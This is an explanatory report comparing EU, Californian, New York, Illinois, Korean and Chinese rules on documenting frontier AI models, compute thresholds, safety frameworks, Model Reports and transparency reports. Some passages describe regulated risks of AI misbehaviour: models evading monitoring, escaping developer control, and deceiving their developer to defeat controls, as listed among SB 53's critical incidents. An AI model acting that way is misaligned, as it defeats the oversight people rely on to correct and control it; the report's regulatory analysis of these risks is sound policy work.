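It is easy to mistake which version of New York's RAISE Act applies and when Illinois requires a transparency report. Governor Hochul signed one version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and substantial amendments in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the Act into line with California's law. In August 2026, *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the accounting firm KPMG, still described the amendments as passing through the legislature. In Illinois, the safety framework and audit are required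 from 1 January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives no separate date for the transparency report, which is therefore due from 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect. For a year, large developers will have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should cause little trouble, because California already requires them to have one.

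### Whether the licence is open

EU law exempts open-source developers from writing technical documentation for the authorities and information for downstream providers, and those based outside the EU don't need a representative there. Open-source developers still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a training data summary.

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer has to let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, make no money from it, and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. Llama 3.1 was free to download, but Meta's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and a restriction of that kind probably disqualifies a model. The European Commission makes clear that the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. None of the three state laws has an open-source exemption.

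### Whether it modifies another model

Most companies that adapt an existing model do not become its provider. In the EU, the Commission treats a company as a provider if its modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. That company has to document only its own changes and the new training data, unless the original carries systemic risk, in which case it also has to notify the Commission.

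Modifiers often can't find out how much compute the original model took. Slaughter and May (2025) explains that they may then use a third of the relevant EU threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. Some summaries present these substitutes as the general rule, but the two can give very different limits. If the developer of a model with 70 billion parameters has disclosed that figure and that it trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, another company can train it on up to 5 trillion more before becoming a provider. If the developer has kept those figures secret and the company can't estimate them, the limit is about 80 billion tokens, roughly a sixtieth as many, so a developer's secrecy about compute can shift legal duties onto its customers.

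The one-third rule applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies a model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that if the original developer trains its model further, it is still the same model, however much compute the training uses. The developer has to update its existing documents, but in the US states it must publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version". A large developer defines what counts as substantial in its own safety framework.

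The state laws have no one-third rule. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has themselves used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that lightly tunes another firm's frontier model therefore seems to fall outside both laws. The Illinois definition is worded slightly differently and is more open to dispute.

### Four models worked through

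These examples assume a new language model that is sold in Europe and throughout the United States in 2026 and uses all its parameters for every token.

| Parameters × tokens | Training compute | What its developer owes in the EU | What its developer owes in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion × 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Technical documentation, information for downstream providers, a copyright policy and a public training data summary | Nothing |
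| 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | All of those, plus notification, risk assessment, incident reporting and security | Nothing |
| 1 trillion × 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | The same as for the 405-billion model | A transparency report; if the developer is large, also risk summaries and a safety framework |

The 8-billion-parameter model would have exceeded the threshold in the Commission's draft, and its developer should still check that it isn't unusually capable for its size. The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model would need only the copyright policy and the training data summary if it released the model under a qualifying open licence. An open licence wouldn't change the obligations for the two larger models.

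The third example uses the figures Meta published for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model of 2024. Meta released the model in July 2024, so its documents aren't due until August 2027, but a developer releasing the same model today would have to provide them immediately.

For the trillion-parameter model, the developer's revenue determines which other requirements apply. If the developer had sales of $300 million in 2025, California would require only the basic report for a release in 2026. If sales then rose to $600 million, the full set of California requirements would apply from January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws also take effect. The model's design matters even more than revenue, because if only 50 billion of the trillion parameters were used for each token, the estimate of training compute would fall to 6 × 10^24, below both the US threshold and the EU's threshold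 for systemic risk.

### South Korea and China

Neither South Korea nor China makes developers publish a safety report at release. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and its safety duties apply to the most advanced systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. Their developers must assess and reduce risks, set up a system to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. Separate rules require companies to tell users when they are dealing with AI and to label generated content. China has no compute threshold. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. The regulator publishes lists of the services that have filed and short descriptions of their algorithms,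 but the assessments are not public.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, in September 2024, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation.

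Legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They excluded models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and removed a provision letting the attorney general make adjustments by regulation.

Defenders of compute thresholds, including Heim and Koessler, reply that a developer can know how much compute a model will use before training starts. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability but the most suitable one at present. California has also told its Department of Technology, which reviews the definitions every year, to favour tests that are simple, that developers can apply in advance and that outsiders can verify. Compute thresholds are simple and can be applied in advance, but they are harder to verify because outsiders usually have to estimate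 the compute used.

This reply is convincing for duties that arise during training, such as the EU's two-week notification. It is much weaker for a transparency report, which is due only at release, when the developer has tested the model and knows roughly how it compares with its rivals. Knowing earlier whether the duty applies still helps a company plan its assessments, but a firm able to train such a model could presumably cope with some uncertainty about what it must file.

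Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, which made Newsom's objection a practical problem. Many used far less, according to IT之家. But some of them advanced the frontier, so these are not the small, specialised models that worried Newsom.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in October 2025 that, by Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had used less compute for GPT-5's main training run than for its predecessor's. At the company's usual pace of growth, the run would have taken 10^27 operations. The article attributed the pause to a shortage of chips and to more efficient ways of improving models, and Epoch's researchers expected growth to resume with GPT-6. KPMG likewise predicted in August 2026 that the number of companies and models above the thresholds could rise rapidly by 2030. In 2026, however, most of Anthropic's models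 were still below the threshold.

SB 53 does not require a transparency report for such models. The duty applies to a "frontier model", which the statute defines by compute alone. In Europe, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, but no California official has that power. The law is less clear when a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a much larger one. The statute counts compute from the original training run and later modifications, but has no rule on whether the larger model's compute counts too.

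Anthropic publishes safety information even for models below the 10^26-operation threshold. IT之家 cites safety scores from the company's recent system cards for four models, including Haiku 5.5, which belongs to its smallest line and is very unlikely to have reached that threshold. Many of these models probably exceed 10^25 operations, in which case Anthropic has to assess their risks for the EU, but most of what it writes for that purpose goes to the regulator.

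Voluntary publication is a weaker guarantee than a legal duty, even when the documents look identical. A developer can publish a voluntary card late or drop it without breaking SB 53. The law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers only frontier models, so anyone challenging a misleading card for a smaller model would probably have to use other laws, such as those on deceptive advertising. Anthropic lobbied for transparency rules and has more reason than most to keep publishing, so its conduct is poor evidence of what a less willing developer would do just below the threshold.

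Kaplan proposed combining several measures, including tests of a finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside companies. The proposal responded to OpenAI's idea of an industry-wide limit based on progress in the main training run, but capability tests would also suit a duty that begins at release. The EU could adopt them fairly easily, since the Commission can change the Act's thresholds and add benchmarks without a new law. In California, the Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would then have to pass an amendment.

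## Documenting a model and reporting its safety tests under the EU AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, inform its downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks, secure their models and report incidents. Most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice, whose three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

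Signing the Code is optional, but the duties apply either way. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an annotated copy of the law, shows that a provider that follows no approved code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Article 53 reserves the presumption of compliance for companies that meet a harmonised European standard, although UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a law firm's guide, says that signatories receive it.

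### Technical documentation and the Model Documentation Form

Article 53 calls for two sets of documentation. One is for the AI Office and national authorities, and covers how the provider trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. The other is for downstream providers, who need to understand what the model can and can't do before they build on it. Annexes XI and XII list the minimum contents of each set. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) combines the two sets into a single Model Documentation Form.

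A signatory must have recorded all the information listed on the Form by the day it puts the model on the EU market, though it may use its own layout. It must update the record when the model changes and keep old versions for ten years after the model went on the market.

Developers should give downstream providers their part of the form without being asked, but officials receive theirs only on request, so a completed form could go years without any official reading it. A request from the AI Office must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only the items strictly necessary for the task at hand. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, typically because they are checking a high-risk product that another company has built on the model.

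The table shows who may see each item. Where the Form requires more detail for one reader than for another, the cells describe what each reader gets.

| Item on the Form | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's legal name; names of the model and its versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence that a copy of the model is authentic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dates of first release and of release in the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
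| Names of any models that this one modifies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture, in about 20 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Key design specifications and the reasons for them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types of input and output, such as text or images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | Inputs only | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
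| Distribution channels | All in the EU, with the level of access | All in the EU, with the level of access | Those open to downstream providers |
| Licence | Link to the text | Link to the text | Type of licence |
| Other assets on offer, such as training data or code | Yes | No | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses, or forbidden ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kinds of system that can, or should not, include the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
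| Tools, hardware and software needed to integrate it | No | No | Yes |
| Stages and methods of training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for the main training decisions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types of data and where they came from, by category | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
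| Subjects, languages and regions the data covers | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the provider cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steps to detect unsuitable sources, such as illegal content | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steps to detect bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training time | In days | A range | No |
| Training compute | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |
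| Compute used to run the model on a benchmark task | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the provider measured compute and energy | Yes | Yes | No |

No item on the Form is intended for the public, but the Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the information.

In places the Form gives customers less than the Act appears to require. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires that downstream providers receive the model's licence and "the architecture and number of parameters". The Form gives them only the type of licence and a range for the number of parameters, such as 100 to 500 billion. A developer could defend the range by citing Article 53, which protects confidential business information in disclosures to customers. But the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a cautious developer would also check its answers against the annex.

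The more serious gap is that the Form has no field for test results. Article 53 includes "the results of its evaluation" in the technical documentation, so a developer that fills in every box still needs to keep its results on file. The Form also has no field for the model's limitations, although customers are supposed to understand them. The Code partly makes up for this by letting downstream providers request whatever else they need to integrate the model and comply with the Act. The developer must publish contact details for these requests and answer within 14 days, unless the circumstances are exceptional. A business that builds on someone else's model should probably ask for the test results in its first request.

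### How the Form compares with a model card

The model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018 and the EU's Form both include the model's name, release date, licence, intended uses and some information about its training data, but they have little else in common.

The Form is much stronger on how the developer made the model. It covers compute, energy, training time, the reasons for design decisions and the origins of the data, which developers have been the most reluctant to disclose. Unlike model cards, the Form has no general exemption for training data and proprietary techniques, but its readers must keep the information confidential.

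A good model card is more useful than the Form for deciding whether to rely on a model, because most of the card's nine sections deal with performance, limitations or ethics. The Form covers the data used for testing, but not the test results or whether the model performs worse for some groups of people than for others. The two documents overlap little, so a developer that has written one still has to write most of the other.

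### The copyright policy and the training data summary

The third duty under Article 53 is to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the developer must find and respect opt-outs, which copyright holders use to exclude their works from text and data mining, for example with a machine-readable instruction to web crawlers. According to UGGC Avocats, signatories also commit to preventing their models from producing infringing material and to giving copyright holders a contact point for complaints. The Act does not require developers to publish the policy.

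Article 53 requires every provider to publish a summary of its training data. In the Commission's template, issued in July 2025, the provider first gives general facts about itself, the model and the size of the data. It then lists the data sources by category: public datasets, private datasets from third parties, web crawling, user data, synthetic data and anything else. Finally, it describes how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

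The template requires a developer that scraped the web to name the domains from which it scraped the most content. Most developers have to list the top 10%, and small ones the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. No developer has to list individual works. A novelist can therefore find out whether a site that hosts pirated books was among a model's main sources, but generally not whether the model was trained on a particular novel.

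### The safety framework for models with systemic risk

A developer of a model with systemic risk first notifies the Commission, usually well before release. The Code then requires a safety framework. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) specifies the framework's contents in far more detail than the Seoul commitments did. Every framework must address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The developer must also look for other risks, such as those to privacy or democratic processes.

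For each of the four risks, the developer defines tiers by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the current model has reached. The framework describes the safeguards needed at each tier and how the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case tests understate what the model can do or users get around the safeguards. If the developer judges a risk unacceptable, it may not release the model until it has reduced and reassessed the risk.

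The developer must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must state its assumptions. This requirement is unusual because an honest forecast reveals what the company expects of its future products.

The framework must explain who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this as the part of its commitment that most needs clarifying, and gives developers a detailed checklist. The Code divides the work into overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that it is adequate. A company is presumed to have divided the work properly if, among other things, the executive in charge of monitoring doesn't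 also run research or product development.

A developer must finalise its framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission or two weeks before release, whichever comes first. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. At least once a year after releasing a model, the developer must assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether the developer has followed it, and record any lapses and why they happened. When it changes the framework, it must add a log explaining what changed and why. If the developer publishes the log, it is useful to anyone checking a Seoul promise.

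### The Model Report

The Model Report applies the framework to a particular model. The Code sets out its contents in five measures:

| Measure | What the developer must report |
|---|---|
| 7.1 Description | Architecture, capabilities, training method and data; expected uses; the versions on offer; the rules the model should follow, including topics it should refuse and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything) |
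| 7.2 Reasons for release | A detailed case that the risks are acceptable; conditions that would undermine that case; how the company made its decision and whether outsiders influenced it |
| 7.3 Evidence | Risk estimates with and without safeguards; all relevant test results and methods; at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test; safety and security measures; plans for developing the model over the next six months |
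| 7.4 Outside reports | Available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification if no external evaluator took part |
| 7.5 Wider changes | Anything about the model that alters the general picture of risk, such as a much cheaper training technique or reasoning that people find harder to read |

The random samples matter because a summary score can hide a broken test. A model may appear unable to complete a dangerous task when it refused to try or a software bug stopped it halfway. An official who reads the samples might notice this, and can ask the developer for more.

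The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time it puts the model on the market, and may redact only what national security law requires. The developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and has received an interim version without delay. The interim version needs to contain only the reasons for release and the wider changes (measures 7.2 and 7.5). The AI Office may therefore have the developer's argument that the model is safe, but not most of the evidence for it, for about three weeks after release.

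Suppose a developer notifies the Commission of its first such model on 1 February 2027 and releases it on 3 May. It must finalise its framework by 1 March and, if it takes until then, give the AI Office a copy by 8 March. The Model Report is due on 3 May or, if the AI Office accepts a delay, on 24 May, ignoring public holidays. Neither document needs the AI Office's approval. The notification and the framework give officials some warning that a powerful model is coming, but officials may not see how it performed in tests until the day of its release or later.

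The developer must update the report if it has reason to think its case for release no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or because the model has gained new tools. If the developer's own changes to the model undermine that case, it must finish the new assessment and the update before offering the changed version. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one already assessed. The developer must send each update to the AI Office within five business days of giving it final approval.

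Small and mid-sized companies may write less detailed reports. Any developer may cover several models in one report if readers couldn't understand the assessment of one without the others.

Developers must report serious incidents separately to the AI Office. After learning of its model's involvement, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

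### When outsiders have to test the model

A developer of a model with systemic risk must have qualified outside evaluators test it, in addition to its own staff. The evaluators must be independent of the developer in their finances and management, and have expertise in the risk they are testing for. The developer must give them enough time and adequate access, which may include a version of the model with few safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, so a developer that allows only a week should be able to justify it.

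There are two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which is usually an earlier one that the developer has fully assessed and reported. The new model has to score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The exception also requires that the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and knows of no difference between the two that would make it more dangerous. This mostly helps developers that release smaller, cheaper versions of a flagship. The comparison is made separately for each risk, so a model that is no better than its predecessor at cyberattacks but much better at biology still needs outside testing for biological risk.

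A model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can also serve as a reference model, even if it never had a Model Report. The developer must still know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. Capabilities have grown so quickly since then that few new flagship models could pass this comparison, though small models might.

The second exception covers a developer that has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. It must have started the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it found. It may then release the model without outside tests, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The exception seems reasonable while few organisations can do this work. But developers could come to rely on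 it routinely, since one that offers unattractive terms will attract fewer evaluators. A developer must justify its use of either exception in the Model Report, so the AI Office can at least ask to see the call and the replies.

After release, the Code also requires developers to offer an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, to the models' written reasoning and to versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Developers must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

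### What reaches the public

Most of this information goes to the AI Office or to customers:

| Document | AI Office | Downstream providers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | On request | Their part of the Form | If the developer chooses |
| Training data summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety framework | In full | No right to it | A summary, "if and insofar as necessary" |
| Model Report | In full | No right to it | A summary, "if and insofar as necessary" |
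| Serious incident reports | Yes | No right to them | No duty to publish |

Measure 10.2 of the Safety and Security chapter requires developers to publish summaries only as far as necessary "to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Developers may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The published summary of a Model Report must still include "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The measure sets no deadline, and developers needn't publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe or safer.

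It is hard to say when publication is necessary, and the measure names nobody to decide in advance, so in practice the developer decides first. The case for publishing is stronger than the case against, because signatories agreed to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks. Publication lets other experts find mistakes in a developer's tests, and hospitals or software companies can't prepare for risks they haven't heard of. A developer could still argue that publishing a summary adds nothing to the assessment of risk because the AI Office already has the full report.

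A missing public safety report is therefore not necessarily a breach of EU rules. The developer may have considered publication unnecessary, or may have sent the AI Office everything on time but delayed publication. A missing training data summary is clearly a breach once the duty to publish one applies to the model. The lack of an unconditional EU duty to publish safety results matters most for models with systemic risk that fall below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, because no US law unconditionally requires their developers to publish those results either.

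### Who signed, who signed in part and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with smaller European companies such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported about 26 signatories at the launch in 2025, and the largest developers among them have stayed. Apple and the three Chinese companies that joined the Seoul commitments are not on the Commission's list.

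Signatories mainly gain an easier relationship with the regulator. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises them less paperwork and more predictability, because it will concentrate on whether they keep to the Code. They also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. Signatories still need to explain their practices. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that in July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code.

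xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It announced the decision on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The company said that it supports AI safety, but objected that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

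Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", and complained of legal uncertainties and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta must still meet the duties in Article 53 and, for models with systemic risk, Article 55.

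### Whether the Code goes beyond the Act

Kaplan's charge is easiest to defend for the Safety and Security chapter. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The chapter also calls for forecasts of future capabilities, a six-month development plan, a healthy "risk culture" and free access for outside researchers, none of which Article 55 mentions. The Act's preamble lists independent external testing as an alternative to internal testing, whereas the Code requires it, with two exceptions. A company could reasonably think it hadn't agreed to any of this when the Act became law.

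In a joint statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the chapter respond that the Code is a voluntary tool and the chapter is "a way of complying" with one subset of the Act's obligations. On this view, the Code can't exceed the Act because a developer that dislikes its methods may choose others. The chapter itself lets a signatory replace most of the listed security measures with others that achieve the same objectives, and the preamble encourages new methods that work as well or better.

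A second reply is that someone had to fill in the detail, because a bare duty to assess and mitigate risks leaves developers unsure how much testing is legally enough. Samwald and colleagues tie each commitment to a provision of the Act, and most of what they ask for could plausibly count as assessing or reducing risk. The AI Office can use the development plan, for instance, to see what it should prepare for.

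It is less clear how voluntary the Code is in practice. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers before the authorities, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects a provider either to have signed the Code or to comply "with its three chapters another way". If he is right, officials are judging even companies that rejected the Code by its contents, and Meta has gained less by refusing to sign than it may have hoped. But this is one practitioner's impression of the first round of requests, and the Act itself requires only adequate means of complying with its articles.

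The charge is much weaker for the Transparency chapter. Its Form gives customers less information about a model's size and licence than Annex XII requires, and has no field for the test results that Article 53 mentions. Companies have also objected to different parts of the Code. xAI accepted the longest and most demanding chapter and rejected the two that apply to every provider, so complaints about the Code as a whole are a poor guide to which duties companies find hardest to accept.

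### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left these duties in place. The Commission's copy of the Act, updated to 27 July 2026, marks every passage that the Omnibus added or changed, and it marks nothing in Article 53 or Annex XII. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists no change to the Article 55 duties among the main amendments.

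The confusion arises because the Omnibus did postpone other deadlines. Rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, now start in December 2027 or August 2028. Those rules cover products and their uses, and the delay doesn't extend to providers of general-purpose models. The Omnibus also widened the AI Office's supervision to some AI systems that a provider builds on its own model. It appears to have changed who judges the Code as well. Previously, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, decided together whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Under the current wording of Article 56, the Commission decides, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

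A second code of practice, on labelling AI-generated content, adds to the confusion. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations have signed it. Signatories have promised to mark synthetic images, sound and text, but may not have promised to document their models or report their safety tests.

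## Publishing a safety framework and a transparency report under US state law

California requires less testing than the EU but more publication. A developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice sends its full results to officials and publishes a summary only as far as necessary. Under California's SB 53, a developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of its risk assessments whenever it releases a frontier model. Governor Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois later copied most of its wording, so the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) is the best single text to work from in all three states.

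### Which risks the documents must cover

Nearly every duty in SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk", which has a narrow definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do at least one of the following:

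- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

A developer may leave out dangers from information already available in much the same form without an AI model, and harm to which its model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes bias and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs, the second of which the EU's Code covers. A report that omits bias can therefore comply with SB 53 but still break the developer's promise to the White House.

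### What the safety framework must contain

A large developer must publish a safety framework prominently on its website and describe in it how the company approaches ten subjects:

| Subject | What a reader should be able to find |
|---|---|
| Standards | How the company uses national, international and industry standards |
| Thresholds | How it defines the capabilities that could make a model a catastrophic risk, and how it tests for them |
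| Safeguards | How it reduces the risks that those tests reveal |
| Release decisions | How it reviews the tests and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company |
| Outside assessors | How it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards |
| Updates | What leads it to revise the framework, and how much a model must change before it needs a new transparency report |
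| Security | How it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, including by its own staff |
| Incidents | How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents |
| Internal governance | How it makes sure that its staff carry out these processes |
| Internal use | How it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight |

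California's statute lists the subjects a framework must address but sets almost no standards for them. It lets each company choose its own thresholds and decide how precisely to state them, whereas the EU's Code requires measurable tiers of capability. A framework that promises outside testing "where appropriate" covers the subject of outside assessors, even if it commits the company to very little.

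A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review may lead to no changes. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The published framework may therefore be out of date when a model is released. Suppose a company relaxes a safeguard on 1 March 2027 and releases a model under the new rules on 10 March. It appears to have until 31 March to publish the revised framework, so for three weeks readers may compare the model's transparency report with a framework that no longer applies. A careful company would publish the new framework before or with the model.

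### How the law makes a company's own framework binding

Companies wrote the first safety frameworks voluntarily, many of them to keep the promise they had made at Seoul, and a company that ignored its own framework risked little more than its reputation. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework and "comply with" it. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for violations, including failure to comply with the framework.

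If a company's framework promises that outside experts will test every flagship model for biological risks before release, and the company releases one without those tests, it has violated California's SB 53, even though the law itself doesn't require outside testing. To look for such a breach, a reader needs the version of the framework in force on the day of release. The reader can then compare the promises that are specific enough to check with what the company reports about the model.

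The drawback is that a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. Stelling and colleagues had already found companies' frameworks too vague for outsiders to hold the companies to them, and SB 53 gives companies a new reason to keep them vague. The duty to publish and justify every material change partly offsets this, because a company has to delete a promise publicly, but it doesn't help if the framework was vague from the start.

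The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company can discover a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. The statute itself imposes no such duty, but the company has to describe in its framework how it applies safeguards, and then do what it described. Whether it must reduce the risk therefore depends on what it wrote. A court could enforce "we will suspend access until the risk is below our threshold", but "we will consider further safeguards" hardly creates a duty. Under the EU's Code, by contrast, a signatory may not release a model whose risks it judges unacceptable.

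### What the transparency report must contain

The transparency report concerns a single model. Every frontier developer owes the first seven items below, and a large one owes all eleven.

| Content of the report | Who must include it |
|---|---|
| The developer's website | Every frontier developer |
| A way for members of the public to contact the developer | Every frontier developer |
| The model's release date | Every frontier developer |
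| The languages it supports | Every frontier developer |
| The kinds of output it produces, such as text or images | Every frontier developer |
| Its intended uses | Every frontier developer |
| General restrictions or conditions on its use | Every frontier developer |
| A summary of the catastrophic risk assessments made under the safety framework | Large frontier developers |
| A summary of their results | Large frontier developers |
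| A summary of how far outside evaluators took part | Large frontier developers |
| A summary of the other steps taken to follow the framework for this model | Large frontier developers |

The first seven items could all appear on an ordinary product page. They do not include test results or the model's limitations, both of which were in the 2018 model card, so a smaller frontier developer can comply without disclosing anything about safety.

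The four summaries contain the safety information, but the statute sets no length or level of detail for them. It doesn't require outside evaluators either, so a large developer that used none can comply by saying so, much as it could under the Seoul commitments. The law encourages but doesn't require companies to match or exceed the industry's best practice in these disclosures.

A system card or model card that contains the required information counts as the transparency report, so a developer doesn't need to write a separate document. The developer may redact material such as trade secrets if it explains what kind of material it removed and why.

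The deadline is stricter than in the voluntary commitments or the EU's Code. A developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and the law allows no grace period.

Under SB 53, a preview open to ordinary customers still counts as deployment, so a company can't easily avoid publishing by calling a launch a "preview" or an "experiment". The company could argue that the exception for testing applies because it opened the preview mainly to collect feedback, but that argument would be weak if it also charged for the service or advertised it.

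### What the state receives in confidence

A model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it, for instance if it evades monitoring on the company's own computers. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing. The public can't obtain the summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law.

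All frontier developers, whatever their size, must report critical safety incidents to the same office. The law recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to or theft of those weights, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to defeat controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

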